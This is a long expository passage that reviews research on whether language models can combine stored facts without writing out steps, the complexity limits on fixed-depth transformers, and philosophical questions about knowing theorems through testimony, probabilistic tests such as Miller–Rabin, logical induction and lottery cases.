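Early evidence showed that writing out the steps helps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 result in which a model with six billion weights solved 20.6 per cent of a set of school word problems when it wrote out its working, but 5.2 per cent when researchers trained it to give only the answer.

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described an even simpler failure, which they called the reversal curse. They trained models on invented sentences of the form "A is B" and found that the models couldn't answer when asked who B was. GPT-4 could usually name a celebrity's parent, but was much worse at naming the celebrity when given the parent. Inferring "B is A" from "A is B" is among the easiest steps in logic, and models could do it when the sentence was in the prompt. They had trouble only when they had to recall the sentence from training.

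In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with two facts. They trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts and then asked two-hop questions about them. The models did well with a chain of thought. Without one, they failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was a fact they had learned from ordinary text. So these models could make some latent inferences, but success depended on how they had learned the facts.

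*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) summarises work by other researchers who looked inside the network. Given the words "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", models identified the singer internally, but there was weaker evidence that they then used him to find the mother. Biran and colleagues found that the bridge entity (the singer, in this example) appeared in early layers and the second step happened in later ones. When they copied activations from a late layer back into an earlier one, giving the network more layers to finish the second step, it correctly answered up to 66 per cent of the questions it had previously got wrong. In those cases the model seems to have originally found the bridge entity too late to look up the second fact.

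Also in 2024, a study of small transformers (the type of network behind nearly all language models) found that they could learn to combine facts, but only if training continued long after they had memorised the training examples. This delayed improvement is called grokking. Even then, the models failed to combine facts that had appeared only on their own in training.

### Why holding both facts is not enough

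Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation for that failure. They trained an eight-layer transformer on an artificial world of entities and relations. The model saw every single fact, but only some of the facts also featured in two-hop training examples. Call those facts practised and the rest unpractised. The researchers then asked new two-hop questions of four kinds:

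| First fact | Second fact | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| practised | practised | perfect after long training |
| unpractised | practised | improved later still |
| practised | unpractised | stayed near chance |
| unpractised | unpractised | stayed near chance |

Only the second fact had to be practised, because of where the model does each step. It works out the bridge entity by the fifth layer, so the layers above have to look up the second fact from an internal representation of the bridge. But when the model learned that fact by itself, its lower layers learned to find the answer, and its upper layers learned only to pass the answer to the output. The model had therefore stored the fact in layers that the computation has already passed by the time it needs the fact.

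Two repairs support this account. Zhang and colleagues first gave the upper layers extra training on the unpractised facts, presented as internal representations instead of words. This training included no two-hop examples, yet the model became much better at the two kinds of question it had failed. They also tried making the model run the same layers twice, so that the second run could use what the lower layers had stored. The model then succeeded on all four kinds of question.

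These results make it harder to say what the model knows explicitly. It could use an unpractised fact to answer a direct question, but not as the second step of an inference. This resembles the fragmented minds that Stalnaker and Lewis described, in which different bodies of information guide different actions. In the model, though, researchers can identify the layers responsible and change them.

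Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, ran a similar test in ordinary English. They invented 100,000 people, each with a friend, an enemy, and attributes such as a birthday, birthplace and employer. They trained small GPT-2 models (124 million to 774 million weights) on the biographies. For some of these people, the training text also included two-hop statements, in nine combinations of formats. For the rest, it included only single facts.

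A model trained without any two-hop text answered 97 per cent of single questions correctly, but only about 1 per cent of two-hop questions. With the most effective format of two-hop text, accuracy on questions left out of the final round of training rose to 76 per cent for people who had featured in such text. For everyone else it stayed at 1 or 2 per cent, whatever the format. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at about that level for both groups.

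Naming the bridge in the training text didn't help by itself. Models whose two-hop statements all named the friend stayed at 2 per cent. Models whose two-hop statements all left the friend out, as the test questions did, reached 54 per cent in plain English and 71 per cent in a more structured format. Using both kinds of statement raised the plain-English figure to 68 per cent but made little difference in the structured format. The models that reached 76 per cent had seen both kinds of statement in both formats.

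Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general way of combining facts. Even the 76 per cent may partly reflect memory, since the extra text consisted of two-hop statements about those same people. But the models were small, and the world had only two relations between people. Ordinary text often mentions related facts together, and the researchers accept that this might give larger models the exposure theirs lacked.

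### Do the steps happen in order?

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes a case where a model answers a two-hop question in the order one might expect, finding the bridge first and then the answer. The researchers gave Gemma-2-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, lists such as "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Shanghai," where the right continuation is Beijing. The prompt doesn't mention countries.

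They located a few components in the middle of the network that seemed to represent the country. To test this, they ran the model on a second prompt that paired universities with telephone codes and ended with a university in, say, Switzerland. Then they copied those components' activations into a run on the original prompt. If the components represented the country and nothing else, the model should answer with the Swiss capital, although neither prompt had asked for it. In one experiment, the predicted capital became the model's top answer more than 40 per cent of the time, after typically ranking in the hundreds or thousands before the swap. A smaller model in the same family had only a weak and noisy version of this mechanism.

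Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found that this tidy picture breaks down for longer chains. They used questions about real facts with up to four hops, and first checked whether the model could answer every single-hop question involved. When it could, it still often failed the full question. These figures, calculated from their counts, show how often each model got the full question right when it knew all the parts:

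| Hops | GPT-J-6B | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 44% | 59% |
| 3 | 27% | 41% |
| 4 | 19% | 41% |

To find out when each entity became available, Liu and colleagues copied activations from each layer into another prompt and recorded what the model wrote. On two-hop questions, the intermediate entity, or bridge, became readable before the answer, as expected. But on four-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer was readable from the last word of the question at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge became readable from the name in the question at layer 5.6. A strict step-by-step process couldn't produce the answer before the entity it depends on.

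One proposal is that early layers recall many loosely related things at once, including possible answers, and later layers select among them. This is plausible for questions about real people and places, where the answer is often associated with other words in the question. But the activations might represent an entity even when researchers have trouble decoding it, so the order in which researchers can decode things isn't conclusive evidence of the order in which the network computes them.

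This weakens the idea that a correct latent answer is just an unwritten derivation. In Ana's derivation, she has to miss her connection before she can get to Lyon. A network that recalls "Lyon" from the general subject and then finds support for it reaches the same conclusion in a different way.

### How far larger models get

The most direct way to measure how many steps a model can take is to put all the premises in the prompt, so that the model has nothing to recall. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used diagrams with a central point and several branches of equal length. The prompt lists the links in the diagram and names the end of one branch. The model must immediately say which point next to the centre leads there. Since all the branches look alike near the centre, the model can do better than guessing only by tracing links, most naturally backwards from the end.

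The researchers trained each model on branches of a single length and rewarded only correct final answers. The longest branches on which the models did better than chance were as follows:

| Model and condition | Steps |
| --- | --- |
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, with further training | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt and reasoning switched off | 7 |
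| Models allowed to write their steps | 20 |

Twenty was the longest branch tested, and the models learned to handle it after only 20 rounds of adjustment to their weights. The other figures are based on a lenient standard, since a model counted as succeeding at a length if its accuracy was detectably above guessing for at least one number of branches. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and newer models may do better. However, GPT-4o managed only two more steps than the small transformer, which had 1.6 million weights.

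Part of the limit comes from training. Models trained on problems of six, seven or eight steps did no better than guessing, but the best models trained on five-step problems could solve problems of up to eight steps. Xu and colleagues also cite work in which small transformers learned to take at least 15 steps almost perfectly because their training mixed short problems with long ones. So a network may be able to carry out an inference that it would never learn from feedback only on whether its final answers are right.

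Brauer and colleagues tested larger open models on arithmetic and recall. Some questions required adding a given number to a fact, such as Mozart's age at death. Others required adding two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, or finding the last letter of a name that the model had to recall. In the equation task the prompt might include *x* = 51 and *y* = 2*x* − 21 and ask for 3*y* − 79, which is 164. The models had to answer without writing anything, or after a row of meaningless dots or a similar filler. The first figure in each cell is accuracy without filler and the second is accuracy with it:

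| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fact plus a given number | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Sum of two facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Last letter of a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing, got 39 per cent of the two-fact sums and 31 per cent of the equations right with its reasoning suppressed and no filler. With filler, it got 48 and 46 per cent right.

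The dots contain no information, but the network performs additional computation at each one. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, points out that a written chain of thought adds both computation and words, so an improvement in accuracy doesn't by itself show which of the two helped. On the equations, extra computation without words was enough to double DeepSeek V3's accuracy. This result doesn't show whether the words in a chain of thought match the computation behind them.

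DeepSeek V3 was asked to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6), and it sometimes gave the wrong sum after a row of dots. In these cases, Brauer and colleagues could usually still read both numbers from its activations, but not their total. The model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them. This is good evidence that an inference can fail even when both premises are active, and not just stored in the weights.

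*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models using little or no written reasoning were excellent at addition but very poor at multiplication and division. Models that reasoned at length did better, but used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation.

### What a fixed number of layers allows

A transformer's forward pass has the same number of layers however long the input is. Complexity theorists study what this rules out by comparing transformers with circuits. *Let Me Think!* (2025) describes the relevant class of problems, TC⁰. For each input length, a problem in TC⁰ can be solved by a circuit of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1. The number of gates can grow polynomially with input length, but the depth, which is the longest chain of gates from input to output, must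 stay below a fixed limit.

The main theorem is that, for any transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision, some function in TC⁰ gives almost exactly the same output. So no such transformer can solve a problem outside TC⁰ in one pass for inputs of every length.

Graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a route joins two points in a network, is probably outside TC⁰, even when every link runs both ways. Inference from conditionals is a version of this problem with one-way links, where statements are the points and each "if X then Y" is a link from X to Y. If Ana knows *p* and has a long, shuffled list of such conditionals, *r* follows exactly when there is a route from *p* to *r*. The problem is at least as hard with one-way links as with two-way links. So if connectivity is outside TC⁰, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can tell in a single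 pass, for lists of every length, whether a conclusion follows. These inferences have depth zero on D'Agostino and Floridi's measure because they need no suppositions, but their length can make them hard for a fixed number of layers.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer with fixed depth stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially with the input. Filler tokens count as width, so the dots can let a model use its layers more fully but can't lift this theoretical limit. Adding layers as the input grows probably does lift it, and the number needed grows slowly. If each round of computation doubles the length of the chains the network has joined up, ten rounds are enough for a chain of a thousand conditionals.

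Writing lifts the limit because each written token becomes input to another pass through all the layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes proofs that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer with an unlimited tape, by writing a record of each step and reading it back to work out the next. With no limit on how much it may write, an idealised transformer can therefore compute anything that any computer can. But if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer is still confined to TC⁰.

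The steps don't have to be in words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a transformer running its layers repeatedly can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds. The theory requires more sequential steps, which current models usually get by writing.

These results rest on several assumptions. Nobody has proved that connectivity lies outside TC⁰, though most complexity theorists believe it does. Some proofs about writing out steps use simplified forms of attention (how a transformer combines information from different positions) or numbers of unlimited precision. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* quotes a warning from one of the original papers that transformers with fixed precision can't imitate every Turing machine. Real models also have a limit on how much text they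 can take in.

The theorems also concern inputs of growing length, and they establish which functions some setting of the weights could compute, not which ones training will find. They don't predict that GPT-5.4 should stop at seven steps, and they don't explain the two-hop failures, since two lookups need only a fixed number of layers. Experiments match the theory only in part. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports that writing out the steps helped transformers with few layers on problems that have to be solved step by step. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* found that it helped on problems thought to need many sequential steps but not on problems in TC⁰. But multiplication is in TC⁰, and models are bad at it unless they can write out the steps. Presumably suitable weights exist, but ordinary training doesn't find them.

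### Counting the theorems a model hasn't mentioned

A model may also have stored a theorem that it has never been prompted to mention, which is different from having failed to derive it. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the number of such theorems with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If a survey finds many species only once, it has probably missed many more.

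They asked each of nine models for 20 theorems, 30,000 times over. They checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, merged different names for the same theorem, and counted how many theorems had come up once, twice, three times and so on. Write *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₃ for these counts. In its simplest form, the method predicts that asking the same number of questions again would produce this many new theorems:

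*n*₁ − *n*₂ + *n*₃ − …

If 100 theorems came up once, 30 twice, 10 three times and none more than three times, the formula predicts 80. It becomes unstable for much larger samples, so Li and colleagues used a smoothed version to estimate what 100 times as many further questions would produce.

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Share seen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
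| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |

They say that, across their experiments, models typically express only 20 to 50 per cent of what they know. That doesn't fit the theorem counts, in which seven of the nine models had already shown more than half of their estimated total.

The totals are hard to believe as measures of knowledge. They imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet knows about a seventh as many theorems as a Llama model with only three billion weights. More likely, Claude gave much the same list each time. The method assumes that each theorem comes up at its own constant rate, independently of the others, but names in a list of 20 are unlikely to be independent. A theorem that the prompt never brings up has a rate of zero, even if the model could state and prove it when asked.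 The estimates also changed with the wording of the prompt, although the number of theorems a model knows shouldn't depend on how it is asked.

The researchers tested their predictions by hiding part of the data. The predictions were accurate, but the tests only covered samples up to three times larger than the part they kept, not a hundred times larger. They also acknowledge that knowing a theorem's name isn't the same as understanding it. At best, the method estimates how many theorem names a model would eventually produce in response to one kind of request. It does not measure which theorems the model could derive but hasn't stored.

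### Missing a conclusion and missing a logical truth

Most of the two-hop experiments concern contingent truths, such as the fact that Zinedine's closest friend was born on 4 June. The logical truth is the conditional "if Zinedine's closest friend is Thierry, and Thierry was born on 4 June, then Zinedine's closest friend was born on 4 June". A model can accept this conditional and still fail to give the date when it has to recall the two facts from training.

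There is good reason to think that models often recognise the logic they fail to apply to stored facts. Karmim and colleagues cite studies in which models that failed to combine stored facts could combine facts given in the prompt. Models could also reverse "A is B" when the sentence was in the prompt. Answering correctly from premises in the prompt takes much the same inference as recognising that the conditional from those premises to the answer is true. The two-hop failures therefore show that a model hasn't applied a piece of logic to what it has stored, but they don't show that it would reject the logic.

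The experiments with all the premises in the prompt come closer to testing knowledge of logical truths. Each outward link in Xu and colleagues' diagrams can be read as "if X then Y". Each neighbour of the centre then has its own long conditional, which says that if all the links hold and we start from that neighbour, we reach the named end. Exactly one of these conditionals is a logical truth, and the model has to pick it out. In a single pass, GPT-5.4 did better than guessing only when the chain had at most seven steps. A model that accepts every short conditional of this kind may therefore be unable to recognise a longer one as true until it can write out the steps.

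## Can a system know a theorem without any proof of it?

A language model that can't derive a theorem may still state it correctly because the theorem was in its training text. Similarly, most people who know Fermat's Last Theorem take it on trust. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. People also come to believe mathematical statements by checking many cases, running randomised tests, and learning what kinds of statement tend to be true. None of this requires deriving the statement, and it isn't obvious when it produces knowledge rather than just confidence.

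### Taking someone's word for it

Mathematicians rely on each other's reports too. In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, Easwaran (2009) describes an analyst who learns that the claim she is trying to prove is equivalent to an axiom about very large infinite sets. She stops work because set theorists have shown that the standard axioms don't settle such axioms, though she hasn't checked their argument. For some theorems, everyone has to rely on others. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, a family of algebraic structures, takes up about 10,000 pages by dozens of mathematicians, and no one person has followed all of it. If reports never gave knowledge, nobody would know this theorem.

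But a report of a theorem can pass on knowledge only if the argument behind it works. Dogramaci (2018) notes in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* that the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Wiles presented in public contained an error. Someone who read about it in 1993 had a true belief and respectable grounds for it, but didn't know the theorem. That reader resembles Dharmottara's travellers, who find water only because some happens to lie under a rock. After Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired the proof, the same words in a newspaper could pass on knowledge.

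Children don't choose their teachers, so a language model's lack of choice over its training text can't by itself rule out knowledge. Most of its training also rewards it for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. How a learner responds to good and bad sources matters more than whether it chose them. Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs positive reasons to trust a speaker or may trust anyone they have no reason to doubt, but on both views a hearer who ignores clear signs of unreliability doesn't gain knowledge.

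Old books describe Fermat's Last Theorem as unproved, amateurs have published hundreds of bad proofs, and recent textbooks state it as a theorem. To predict all of these texts well, a model has to learn to distinguish kinds of source, but it may still not give the careful sources' answer when someone asks it a question. One could test this by training a model on text in which careless sources deny a mathematical result more often than careful sources state it. If the model gave the careless sources' answer, its correct answers elsewhere would owe more to repetition than to anyone checking a proof.

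For a theorem as famous as Fermat's, the many reports that it is true trace back to experts who checked the proof, so a model that believes it has a reasonable claim to know it. The claim is much weaker for an obscure result that appeared once in an unreviewed manuscript. Someone can also learn that a theorem is true without learning which axioms it follows from. Many people who know Fermat's Last Theorem couldn't name suitable axioms, so they don't know the corresponding logical truth, "if these axioms, then the theorem".

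### Checking many cases

Nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Easwaran reports that most mathematicians are quite convinced of it because nobody has found a counterexample. Computers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸.

Other conjectures have looked good for a long time and then failed. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, however far one counts beyond 1, at least half the numbers up to that point have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors separately. Up to 10, for example, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 have an odd number, and 1, 4, 6, 9 and 10 have an even number. The conjecture is true for hundreds of millions of cases, but it fails at 906,150,257. A more extreme example is a standard formula for estimating how many primes there are below a given number. The estimate is too high in every case anyone has calculated,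 but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low. The first such case is probably somewhere near 10³¹⁶, far beyond any case-by-case search.

Easwaran points out that there is no agreed value for how likely a long run of successes would be if Goldbach's conjecture were false, so we can't calculate how much such a run should raise our confidence. Mathematicians have other reasons to believe the conjecture. Larger even numbers tend to be sums of two primes in more ways (10 is such a sum in two ways and 100 in six), so a counterexample seems less and less likely as the numbers grow. This gives us much better reason to believe Goldbach's conjecture than there was to believe Pólya's. But Pólya's conjecture held for 900 million cases and then failed, and anyone who knows this has a good reason not to claim to know Goldbach's.

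### A test that is almost never wrong

The Miller–Rabin primality test also gives evidence without a proof, but here we can calculate how strong the evidence is. To test an odd number *n*, write *n* − 1 as 2ˢ × *d*, where *d* is odd, and pick a number *b* between 1 and *n* − 1. Then:

1. Find the remainder when *b*ᵈ is divided by *n*.
2. Square that remainder and again take the remainder on division by *n*. Do this *s* − 1 times in all.
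3. If the first remainder is 1, or if any remainder on the list is *n* − 1, then *n* passes. Otherwise *b* is a witness that *n* is composite.

A prime always passes the test, because if *n* is prime, *b* raised to the power *n* − 1 leaves remainder 1 when divided by *n*, and the only remainders whose squares leave remainder 1 are 1 and *n* − 1. So a single witness, meaning a base *b* for which *n* fails, proves that *n* is composite. For *n* = 1591, *n* − 1 is 2 × 795, so the test only needs the remainder of *b* raised to the power 795. With *b* = 2, that remainder is 156, which is neither 1 nor 1590. This proves that 1591 is composite without finding its factors, 37 and 43.

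A composite number can pass for some values of *b*, but Michael Rabin proved in 1980 that it passes for at most a quarter of them. The number 1591, for example, passes for only 18 out of 1,590. If we choose *b* at random *k* times, a composite number passes every round with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ, which is about 9 × 10⁻¹³ for twenty rounds.

The probability that a number is composite after it has passed differs from this figure because it also depends on how likely the number was to be prime beforehand. Among odd numbers with 300 digits, composites outnumber primes by roughly 340 to 1. If we pick one of these numbers at random and it passes twenty rounds, the chance that it is composite is at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Five more rounds would more than offset the initial odds in favour of composites.

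Mathematicians use such tests but don't accept them as proofs. The philosopher Don Fallis argued in a series of papers that they have no good epistemic reason for this, meaning no reason to do with finding out what is true. Fallis, in *Probabilistic proofs*, a post to a mailing list, grants that a high degree of certainty isn't enough to make his case, and that he must also show that ordinary proofs have no other epistemic benefit that the tests lack. Easwaran goes through the candidates he considered:

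- Certainty doesn't separate the two, because long proofs can contain mistakes. The classification of the finite simple groups almost certainly contains some, though experts expect to be able to repair them. The chance of an error somewhere in it is far greater than one in a billion.
- One might say that a proof guarantees its conclusion provided nobody has slipped up, whereas the test can go wrong even when everyone carries it out perfectly. But mathematicians also accept proofs with missing steps. Gödel published his second incompleteness theorem with only a sketch of its proof.
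- Nor does it help to say that a proof needs no experience of the world. Mathematicians who carry out long calculations depend on paper, blackboards and computers to preserve what they have written, just as someone who runs the test does.

In *more on probabilistic proofs*, Fallis was even inclined to think that the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, should publish results that rest on such tests.

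Easwaran replies that ordinary proofs are transferable, meaning that a relevant expert who considers the steps will become convinced of the conclusion without having to trust the author. Suppose a paper claims that 1591 is prime and lists eighteen values of *b* for which it passes the primality test, including 85, 295 and 380. Every calculation in the paper is correct, and eighteen random rounds would be very strong evidence. But the author has tracked down all eighteen values for which 1591 passes. To be convinced, a reader would have to take the author's word that the values were chosen at random.

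If mathematicians agreed on a fixed list of values for the test, such as strings of digits from π, an author who needed a prime from some large set could look for a composite number that happened to pass with every value on the list. Readers could also rerun the test with their own random numbers. Easwaran accepts that this makes the result reproducible, like a good experiment, but each reader would be getting new evidence instead of following the author's argument. Jeffrey Jackson replied in the same year that randomised arguments are transferable.

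Transferability explains the practice of journals well. It helps a community check its members' work without giving anyone special authority, and Fallis, in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, accepts that his earlier papers left a gap by considering only individual mathematicians. But because transferability serves the community, it doesn't settle whether someone who has run the test knows the number is prime. She chose the values herself, so she doesn't have to trust an author. Easwaran says the lack of transferability doesn't bear on what an individual should believe, and he leaves open whether mathematicians ought to keep insisting on it.

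Verifying a probabilistic primality test doesn't turn its results into proofs. Hurd (2003), in *Verification of the Miller–Rabin probabilistic primality test*, used a theorem prover to verify an implementation of the test. That removes one source of doubt, but a correct implementation still occasionally passes a composite number.

### Expecting a theorem before its proof

We had to assume that someone could be unsure whether *n* is prime in order to say how much the test should raise their confidence. The laws of probability don't allow this uncertainty because they require logical omniscience, as we saw with the coherence criterion for beliefs in language models. Dogramaci asks whether it was really irrational, before Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, to be less confident of it than of Peano's axioms.

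He builds on Ian Hacking's 1967 suggestion that we need to be certain of a logical truth only once we know that it is one. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) object in *Logical Induction* that relaxing the rules like this doesn't tell us what probability to give a logical truth before we know it is one. They call this problem logical uncertainty. Someone may know exactly what a program does, for example that it works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, and still not know its output. Thinking for longer would remove this uncertainty without any new observation of the world.

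"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 per cent. Each day, a slow deductive process adds some theorems to a finite list, the market sets its prices, and traders buy and sell. A trader is a strategy that sets each day's trades as a continuous function of the prices so far.

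To value a trader's shares on a given day, consider every way of assigning true and false to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems proved so far true. A trader exploits the market if, over all days and all these assignments, its losses never exceed some fixed amount but its gains have no limit. The logical induction criterion is then:

*A market is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy for day n can be computed in time polynomial in n exploits it.*

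Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Until the deductive process proves the sentence, the trader might lose what it has spent. After that, every share is worth a dollar in every remaining truth assignment, and the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit. A market that keeps this price is therefore not a logical inductor.

The criterion has a surprising consequence called provability induction:

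*Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be theorems such that a program can write out φₙ in time polynomial in n. Then the price of φₙ on day n approaches 1 as n grows.*

The program has to write the theorems out quickly, but their proofs can be arbitrarily long. Suppose the price of φₙ on day *n* were below 90 cents for infinitely many *n*. A trader could buy one share on such a day, wait until the deductive process proved that theorem, and then repeat. It would make at least 10 cents each time and never have more than a dollar at risk, so it would exploit the market. The same argument works for any price below a dollar. Similarly, the prices of statements that the axioms refute approach 0.

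Garrabrant and colleagues compare knowing a theorem without a proof to G. H. Hardy's dealings with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for finding theorems without rigorous proofs. After verifying enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before he had a proof. A neural classifier that labelled statements as theorems without giving reasons could be trusted on the same basis.

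Goldbach's conjecture shows the strength and the limits of the result. Suppose it is true. Then "4 is the sum of two primes", "6 is the sum of two primes" and so on are theorems, and a program can easily write them out. A logical inductor will therefore come to expect each one, even if it takes far longer to check them than to assign them probabilities. But if the axioms don't prove the conjecture, the inductor's probability for it will settle strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that no computable method whose beliefs are consistent in the limit can always become certain of a true generalisation as it sees all the instances.

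If a simple market paid out only when someone proved a sentence, its prices would estimate whether the sentence was provable. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that logical induction avoids this by valuing shares across many truth assignments. Even sentences that the axioms leave open can then have sensible probabilities, and the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1.

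A computable logical inductor exists. Its algorithm takes a growing list of efficient traders, gives each a budget that limits its losses, and combines them into one large trader. It then searches by brute force for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*. Such prices exist because traders have to respond continuously to prices, so between a price at which they buy and one at which they sell there is one at which they do neither. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined trader would too. Its daily gains add up to less than a dollar, so neither it nor any trader on the list can exploit the market.

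Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It wastes computing resources and can't identify which questions are worth thinking about. More importantly, provability induction guarantees nothing about any particular day. For each level of confidence, there is a day after which the prices are always that good, but the theorem doesn't limit how late that day may be. The market would still be a logical inductor if all its prices on the first billion days were changed to nonsense.

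A logical inductor's price of 99 cents for a sentence doesn't by itself show that the sentence is likely to be true. We know the Miller–Rabin test's error rate before we start, but with the inductor we have only its record so far. Hardy had only a record to go on too, and we often accept that a person's good record gives us reason to believe them. But the price expresses confidence that a proof will be found, and unless something independently supports the record, that confidence falls short of knowing the theorem.

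### Is a very high probability enough?

In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, the chance that your ticket will lose is 999,999 in a million, but most epistemologists deny that you know before the draw that it will lose. If you did know, you could say so outright, and there would be no point in keeping the ticket. After the draw, you can learn that you have lost by reading the result in a newspaper, even if newspapers misprint lottery results more than once in a million times. So whether you know something can't depend only on how probable it is.

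Lottery cases also arise in mathematics. Some digits of π are so far along that nobody can calculate them. Someone who has no way to predict twelve of these digits should give a probability of 10⁻¹² to their all being 7. The claim that they aren't all 7 has about as much numerical support as the claim that a number is prime after it passes twenty rounds of Miller–Rabin. If the claim about π is true, it also follows from the axioms of arithmetic, but it would be odd to say that we already know it.

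Easwaran points out that a composite number would almost certainly have failed the test, whereas if the digits were all 7, we would still have exactly the same reason to think they weren't. Easwaran thinks that because the test's result depends on the truth in this way, the mathematician is in a better position than the owner of a lottery ticket, and the test may even be a source of knowledge.

In *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, Hamami argues that running a probabilistic primality test doesn't give someone knowledge that *n* is prime. Suppose it did. She also knows that primes have no witnesses (numbers that show *n* is composite), so she can deduce that any number *b* she hasn't tried isn't a witness. Hamami compares her to someone who knows that the balls in an urn are either all white or more than three-quarters black, and who has drawn twenty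 white balls, replacing each one. He thinks we wouldn't say this person knows that the next ball won't be black. If we also accept that people know what they competently deduce from what they know, then the person who ran the test doesn't know that *n* is prime, only that it very probably is.

The draws she has already made from the urn resemble a lottery more than the next draw does. If all the balls are white, the next one can't be black, and if they aren't, it will probably be black. But if *n* were composite, she would have had to be extraordinarily unlucky to miss every witness so far, and the odds are her only evidence that she wasn't. Hamami's conclusion still holds with this change, because anyone who knew that *n* was prime could deduce that she hadn't been unlucky in that way.

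On Martin Smith's account, evidence justifies a belief only if it would be abnormal, and call for an explanation, for the belief to be false given that evidence. If a lottery ticket we expected to lose wins, there is nothing to explain, since some ticket had to win. Hamami applies the same idea to the randomised primality test. If a number passes and turns out to be composite, nobody need have made a mistake, because the theorem behind the test allows for such cases. By contrast, if Fermat's Last Theorem turned out to be false, we would want to know how so many experts had missed the error. So a report can give knowledge even though it is more likely to be wrong than a randomised test.

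Some philosophers disagree with Hamami. Carolyn Morillo and Baron Reed hold that we can know that a lottery ticket will lose, and Alexander Paseau argues that mathematicians can gain knowledge without proof, including by probabilistic methods. Hamami allows that it can be rational to believe that *n* is prime after running the test. But if he is right that the test doesn't give us knowledge that *n* is prime, then learning the result from someone else doesn't either. Suppose a reference table lists a 300-digit number as prime because its compiler ran twenty rounds of Miller–Rabin. A person who looks the number up, or a model trained on the table, knows at most that the number is very probably prime, however trustworthy the table is.

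## What does grasping a proof add to having one?

A person can have a valid proof of a theorem and still believe the theorem for a bad reason. Ingrid gave her lucky numbers, 37 and 43, as the factors of 1591 without having read the multiplication in her desk. Suppose she now reads it and agrees with every line, but still gives the answer only because the numbers are lucky. Epistemologists say that she has propositional justification, meaning good reasons for the answer, but lacks doxastic justification, because she doesn't base her belief on those reasons.

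Basing a belief on a proof takes more than a causal link between them. If Ben believes a theorem because its proof is beautifully typeset, the proof has caused his belief, but his belief isn't based on its argument. Philosophers have found it hard to say exactly what kind of link is needed. A rough test is whether Ben would lose confidence if someone showed him a gap in the argument.

In 2010 John Turri argued that even basing a belief on good reasons isn't enough to justify it, because people can use good reasons badly. He imagined two people who believe that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that the Spurs will play the Pistons. Both conclude from these premises that the Spurs will win. One uses the ordinary rule for conditionals. The other follows a rule on which any two premises support any conclusion. The second person's belief is based on good reasons but isn't justified,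 since the same rule would have supported the conclusion that the Spurs will lose.

Turri therefore reversed the usual order of explanation. On his account, someone has justification for a statement because they have a way of coming to believe it that would make the belief justified. If so, a printed proof that Ben can't follow gives him no justification, except as evidence that its author believed the theorem. But if he could factor 1591 on paper, he may have justification for the answer before he works it out and believes it.

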